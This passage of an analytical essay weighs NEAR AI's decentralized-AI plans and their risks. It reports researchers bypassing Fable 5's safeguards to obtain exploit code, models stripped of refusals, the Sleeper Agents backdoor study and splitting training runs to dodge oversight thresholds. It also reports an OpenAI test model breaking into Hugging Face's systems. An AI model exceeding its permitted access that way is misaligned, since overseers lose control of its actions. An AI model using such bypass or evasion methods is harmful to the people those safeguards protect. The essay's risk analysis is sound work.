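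From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to sustain their current pace of growth for another three to six years. Catching up with the leading labs would take nearly all of that growth, and therefore a network on something like Bitcoin's scale. No AI network pays its participants nearly as much as Bitcoin does. Maymin estimates that Bittensor paid its subnets a total of about $1.2 million a day in March 2026. At that rate, paying out $30 billion would take nearly 70 years.

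The leading labs can also spread training across many sites, with far faster connections between them. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketched a single training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would need 4,800 kilometers of private fiber carrying 100 million times as much data per second as a 60-megabit home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Companies would still rather build on one site while they can get the power, and when Epoch AI wrote, several were planning campuses of 1 to 2 gigawatts. Better methods for distributed training would not give small networks much of an advantage, since the labs could use them too.

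### The runs of 2026

Covenant AI's model is the best evidence of what an open network can do. Training began on September 12, 2025, according to *checkpoint one*, a post from Templar, the subnet that ran it, and the team published the results the following March. At least 70 participants contributed, an average of 17 per round. Since anyone with the hardware could join, a validator had to screen out useless or dishonest work. It tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions. An update that helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned text got a negative score, because that pattern suggests the participant copied someone else's work.

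Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of data exchange, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say participants' upload speeds stayed within 110 megabits per second, but their connections were probably faster. Even after compression, each participant had about two gigabytes to send, which would take more than two minutes at that speed.

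The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on several tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data, and better text may account for some of Covenant AI's results. Even so, strangers on the internet had produced a large, working model.

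Llama 2 came out in 2023, though, and Covenant AI's run used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had reported for earlier runs. The published settings imply a speed of roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That is more than ten times slower than Epoch AI's estimate for the network, and about 4,000 times slower than the frontier data center in Epoch AI's comparison. Epoch AI may have counted hardware that the run did not use. Jack Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant AI used about 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens to hundreds of thousands. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he called the run "a meaningful win" for distributed training.

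Orion-100B had more parameters, but its training run was much smaller. Macrocosmos rented 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers and reached about 65% of the speed it would expect with all of them in one place. It stopped because of the cost after two days, having trained on 1.1 billion word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, a model of that size needs about 2 trillion, or 20 per parameter, which would have taken this setup around seven years.

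Cruz argues that the approach is also cheaper, because the 16 A100 chips that hold one copy of Orion cost $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant AI participant's eight B200s. But the 16 A100s together have less than a third of the rated speed of the eight B200s, so the same amount of computing would probably cost more. The method does reduce the price of joining, to $1.25 an hour for a single chip.

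After Covenant AI left Bittensor, its old subnet switched to the contest behind Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants took the current best model, trained it on their own equipment and submitted the result, which replaced the old version only if it predicted text measurably better. After 70 days and 203 replacements, the model scored 75.3% on MMLU with about 8.6 billion parameters, beating Covenant AI's much larger model. This method shares improvements well and avoids the problem of slow connections, but it doesn't pool hardware, so each participant must be able to train the whole model alone.

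### NEAR AI's plan for a model of its own

NEAR AI originally planned to compete directly with the frontier labs. In *NEAR AI Launches Research Hub to Build the Next Frontier AI Model* (2024), Polosukhin announced plans for a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, 3.4 times as many as Meta's largest Llama. He promised "bigger and better models" than the best-funded companies could build. Researchers would compete each month to train a model of half a billion parameters, and the best would move up through six larger sizes, ending at 1.4 trillion. He expected about 1,000 entrants at the start and 20 people on the final model. Users could copy that model freely but could run it only inside protected hardware, paying for each use.

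Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that such a model could have its own token, which would pay contributors and give its holders the model's income.

Training time was a difficulty as well as the estimated cost of $160 million. If all the parameters were active at once, training would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 20-to-1 rule of thumb. A frontier data center of late 2025 could do that in about nine days, while Covenant AI's network would have needed eight years, even at the higher speed that Epoch AI estimated.

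By the time of that interview, Polosukhin described training from scratch as the "final step", after private inference, shared testing and adapting existing models. NEAR AI does not appear to have announced a finished model or formally dropped the plan. In mid-2026 it was still offering other developers' open-weight models.

### The case for weaker but cheaper models

In June 2026 Polosukhin admitted to Bankless that "the gap is there" between open models and the best closed ones, and said the bottleneck was compute. He said three or four companies were buying nearly all the new capacity due in the next year, and in some cases the year after. NEAR AI wants to pool other people's hardware, and he acknowledged that there would be little to pool if a few companies owned everything. NEAR AI was experimenting with Apple devices as another source of compute.

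He argued that many customers don't need the best model. Agent software can try a cheap model first, switch to a stronger one only when the answer isn't good enough, and run less urgent work in the background at a lower price. Customers in law, medicine and finance also particularly need privacy.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides good evidence for the first part of this argument. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter had open weights. Mozilla found that both open and closed models could handle tasks that would take a person up to eight hours, but only closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it also lists areas where closed models are clearly ahead. For instance, when a model had to find several facts in a text of a million word fragments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's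 V4-Pro scored 41%.

Low prices do not give NEAR AI a particular advantage, because any company can host the same open models. Its distinctive offer is privacy, where it competes with the closed providers. According to Mozilla, closed providers lead in security certification, compliance with American health-privacy rules and terms that bar them from keeping data. A hospital may well find these assurances easier to approve than a hardware certificate, even though they depend on the provider keeping its word.

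### The June forecast

Polosukhin also predicted that open models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within "three to six months", or between late September and late December 2026. Anthropic had just withdrawn Fable 5 because of a US export order, and he argued that the restriction would not limit access to such capabilities for long.

By one broad measure, his prediction nearly came true early. On September 1, the best open model was two points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and cost about 30% as much. The index probably understates Fable 5's lead slightly, because Fable 5 redirects some sensitive requests to a weaker model, and that model's answers counted toward Fable 5's score.

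The gap was wider in demanding professional work. K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81.2 on a test of real software-engineering problems, compared with 86.6 for Fable 5. On expert-graded office work, K3 was 92 points behind on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, so graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. As of September, open models had almost matched Fable 5 on average but not in the work where it was strongest, and the leading closed model was already a point above Fable 5 on the same index.

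Polosukhin's general view, that open models follow a few months behind, has held up better than the specific forecast. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months. Mozilla puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

### Who has to keep releasing models

Decentralized networks did not close that gap. Large companies trained the best open models and chose to release the weights, and seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten came from China. NEAR AI can run those models across many machines, but it has no control over whether companies will release more of them.

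Turing Post describes how Meta, once the leading American supporter of open models, wavered in 2025 and left an opening that Chinese companies filled. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it, while a major American lab returned to releasing them. The supply of open models therefore looks reasonably secure for now, but it depends on decisions that NEAR AI and its users have no part in.

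If the releases stopped, NEAR AI could keep serving the models it already had, but they would soon fall further behind. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, after a year without new open models, closed models could complete tasks close to eight times as long.

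Polosukhin recognizes this risk. He told Bankless that people used to ask why anyone needed decentralized training when good open models were available, and his answer was that they might not always be. This is a sensible reason to keep developing the methods, but decentralized training is far from ready to replace the Chinese labs. In 2026, its largest completed joint run produced a model about as good as one Meta gave away in 2023.

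## Whether decentralization lowers catastrophic risk

Even models weaker than the leading labs' best can affect how dangerous AI is. Polosukhin argues that decentralizing AI protects people from whoever would otherwise control it. Critics answer that it also spreads the means to do harm and makes a dangerous system harder to stop. The two sides often have different dangers in mind. A small group could use AI to seize power, many separate people could misuse it, or AI systems could escape human control. Decentralization could help most against a seizure of power, but it can make the other two dangers worse.

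### A few people seizing power

Polosukhin told Bankless in June 2026 that he expected governments to nationalize the AI labs, because stopping a disruptive technology is easier than adapting to it. A state-run lab would hold people's conversations, work meetings and therapy sessions in one place, and could insert hidden instructions of the kind he warns about. He has a similar worry about commercial pressure from his years at Google, where engineers tested whether each new system made more money. He said AI companies were not yet doing this, but that advertising could lead them to.

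His main example was the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from both, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

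The Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a license for any export of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish the letter when it sent it.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that every model it tested,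 including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

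This episode supports much of what Polosukhin fears. A government shut off a widely used model within hours, without giving its reasons in public, and gained a closer role in future releases. He was also right that a lasting ban on foreigners would push labs toward identity checks. But he spoke a week before the ban ended, and he was unfair to suggest that Anthropic had refused to fix a known problem. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the order came. It also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and open process.

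Polosukhin's answer, as The Defiant summarized it, is that decentralization "removes the off switch". He wants encrypted inference to run on a network that any machine can join. But a single American company still runs NEAR AI's service, so the Commerce Department could presumably send it the same kind of letter. NEAR AI's anonymous access to Claude would not have let users reach Fable 5, since Anthropic had suspended it for everyone. An open-weight model would remain available after such an order, because companies in other countries could keep hosting it even if NEAR AI stopped.

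Some safety researchers also worry that AI could concentrate power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to replace those workers would remove this check. They warn about AI systems built to obey one leader, models with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Their proposed remedies include independent audits and sharing those capabilities among several parties.

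Their subject is frontier labs and governments, not NEAR AI, but the comparison is useful. Private inference makes it harder to spy on users. It does little about exclusive access to the strongest models while those models stay inside the labs, and attestation cannot detect hidden loyalties or other biases built into a model.

### Misuse by many people

Spreading AI among many parties makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but it also means that more of them have to behave responsibly. Suppose 100 companies can each host a dangerous model, and each has only a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

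1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed a related problem in which any member of a group can act alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result.

The company behind a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also watch for abuse and ban customers. When a model's weights are open, other people can remove the refusals, and developers call the result an "abliterated" model. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that once someone runs such a model on their own computer, the company that made it cannot see what they ask. Members of Congress watched a demonstration of these models in April 2026, and one member, Andy Ogles, called it frightening how readily available the models were.

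Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organization, tried to measure the danger in a pilot study in July 2026. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was one written question with no follow-up, in which the testers stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or posed as a researcher. They judged that about a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time.

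Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Two models that outsiders had modified to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100%. Openness did not determine how the unaltered models ranked. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organization had listed, and it included only two models with their refusals removed. Their compliance rates measure how often they complied, not how accurate their answers were, and removing refusals can make a model less capable. The study is good evidence that refusals are unreliable and removable, but it does not show how many more attacks would follow, and it did not evaluate NEAR AI's service.

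On October 29, 2026, NEAR AI began selling abliterated models for cybersecurity and launched NEAR AI Red, a program for security teams. It advertises the models as a private way to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. On November 4 it published *The Right to Run*, a defense of the decision by Abhishek Vaidyanathan. Any account can use the models, and the company says it enforces limits elsewhere.

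Those limits matter because NEAR AI is not supposed to be able to read private prompts. It can suspend accounts, but it would usually need an outside tip or some other sign of misuse before acting. With Fable 5, Anthropic chose instead to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This difference may shrink, since OpenAI is also testing private inference. A provider could also run an automatic filter inside the protected hardware, which would catch some harmful requests without showing prompts to employees, but it would not let investigators review weeks of past activity.

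Another American company, Abliteration, had released a similar product two months earlier, built on an open Chinese model. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported that the product still would not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so even a company that sells uncensored models can build some limits into them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, responding to Abliteration before NEAR AI's launch, was alarmed that American firms were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. His criticism applies to any such service. The US government's voluntary safety checks for new models did not cover open ones.

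Security teams need such models because finding a flaw to fix it looks much the same as finding one to exploit it. Anthropic admits that it set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack while their adversaries face no such limits.

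Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that keeping the best tools from everyone mainly hurts defenders, because attackers already have open models. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. He favors more open releases and wants the strongest closed models to be widely available, but "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". NEAR AI offers access without that kind of monitoring, so his argument supports only part of what it does.

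Elizabeth Seger and colleagues are more cautious. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), they argue that for some future models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits, and that developers should then consider other ways of sharing them. They were writing about open models in general, but their argument matters for a hosting company because a published model cannot be recalled, and because hosting lets customers pay only for what they use instead of buying the hardware for a large model, which few people can afford.

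Polosukhin had given his own defense in June, before NEAR AI launched these models. He told Bankless that society should police what people do, not what they think or ask. He said that even a small model on a laptop can help design a biological weapon, but that making one is the hard part. He therefore argued that governments should control the companies that supply the necessary substances and give the police better tools to see who is buying them. He worries that blocking questions about molecular biology will also stop someone from finding a cure.

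He is right that physical controls are valuable and would still work when a refusal failed, but that is a reason to have both controls and refusals. Tech Against Terrorism argues that small pieces of help can add up over a long conversation and that a model can also encourage someone who is still hesitating, and controls on materials address neither problem.

Polosukhin's argument is weakest in cybersecurity, where NEAR AI sells uncensored models. An attacker needs no restricted substance, and an AI agent can carry out the attack itself, so there may be no later step at which police could intervene. For defense, he wants programmers to prove mathematically that their software is secure, because otherwise each new model will find flaws that the last one missed. He also wants governments to use AI to handle the large volume of activity that other people's AI will generate. Both goals are sensible,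 but attackers can already use uncensored models, and most existing software hasn't been proven secure.

### AI that no one can steer

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Polosukhin told Bankless that a model can be aligned with one person or one company, but not with society, because people and countries disagree. He dismissed anything broader as "lip service". He borrowed an analogy that compares a good AI to your mother, who is always on your side but tells you when you are about to do something stupid.

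Aligning an AI with one person is less controversial among researchers than Polosukhin suggests. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, so alignment with one person is the standard case. But Christiano treats this as a problem researchers still have to solve, while Polosukhin speaks as if it were already available.

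He also overstates how hard it is to go further. People who disagree about morality can still accept common rules, as they do with laws against theft. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argued for seeking fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried something like this on a small scale, asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then training a model to follow the result. A sample from one country doesn't represent humanity, and people who lost a vote may still object, but the experiment shows that a model's rules don't have to come from an individual or a company.

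Aligning an AI with one person doesn't protect anyone else. A fraudster's perfectly loyal AI would help defraud people, perhaps very effectively. Polosukhin's motherly AI would push back against a bad idea, but he justifies this by the user's own interest, so the AI might not object to a scheme that hurts only strangers.

Owning a model also doesn't ensure that people can steer it. In August 2026, 商傳媒 reported that an OpenAI model being tested had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI had built the model and was running the test itself, and a user with a private copy would have had fewer staff and less equipment to notice a problem.

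Polosukhin's closest reply came in 2025 on the TWIML AI Podcast, where he recommended open training partly to protect against "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behavior. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this danger is real in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Open training could help outsiders find such a trigger if someone had planted it in the data, but it would help much less with a goal that emerged from ordinary training.

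His proposal for mathematical guarantees on what an AI agent may do is more promising, because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. NEAR AI's agent software, IronClaw, is meant to keep an agent from leaking its owner's data or taking foolish actions. A strict payment limit, for example, would hold even if the model tried to bypass it, as long as the software enforcing it was sound. A precise rule against deceiving or manipulating people is much harder to write. The owner also has to want the limits, so they offer little protection against an owner who intends harm.

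Decentralized training would also make AI harder to oversee, a problem that Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan examine in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Many oversight proposals rely on frontier models needing an enormous data center. A government can find the building, require its owner to report large training runs and, if necessary, order a halt. Training methods that work over slow connections make each of these steps harder.

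If a country required every data center to report any job above 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided evenly among 20 sites would not have to be reported, because each site would use only 5 × 10²⁴. Kryś and colleagues call such splitting "compute structuring". They also expect that more groups will be able to train capable models, and warn that dispersed runs will be harder to detect and shut down. If one country ordered its participants to stop, those elsewhere could continue.

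The paper distinguishes a company that spreads a training run over its own sites from a network of independent volunteers. A company still has managers whom a regulator can contact, while a volunteer network may have nobody with the authority to stop the run. The paper discusses these methods in general, not NEAR AI. It also recognizes benefits, including less concentration of power and training on private data that its owners would not otherwise share.

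Governments would still have some control over decentralized AI. Kryś and colleagues point to export controls on chips, since a dispersed network needs advanced hardware too. Today's networks also have identifiable people behind them, as Covenant AI's did, and governments could put pressure on Intel and NVIDIA, which NEAR AI relies on. These measures should be enough for now, because decentralized training runs remain far smaller than the labs' own. They would be less effective if the networks became as large and leaderless as their supporters hope, and governments could not use them to retrieve a model after its developers had published it.

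Polosukhin values the lack of an off switch, but the same feature worries researchers who study loss of control. A network that keeps running when a government acts unjustly would also keep running if a government rightly tried to stop a dangerous model.

In the same Bankless interview, Polosukhin said that some safety rules are needed and that they should be explicit and visible to everyone. Developers could even keep a model's weights secret on a decentralized network, as long as users could identify the model and see what it would not do. He objected that Fable 5 had at first passed some questions to a weaker model without making this clear. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said it would notify users whose requests it blocked.

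Visible rules would protect users from hidden censorship and let outsiders judge whether a restriction is reasonable. They would not do much against misuse as long as following them is optional. Polosukhin gave the example of a customer who finds that a model won't discuss biotechnology and uses another one. Someone planning an attack could switch models as easily as a legitimate researcher.
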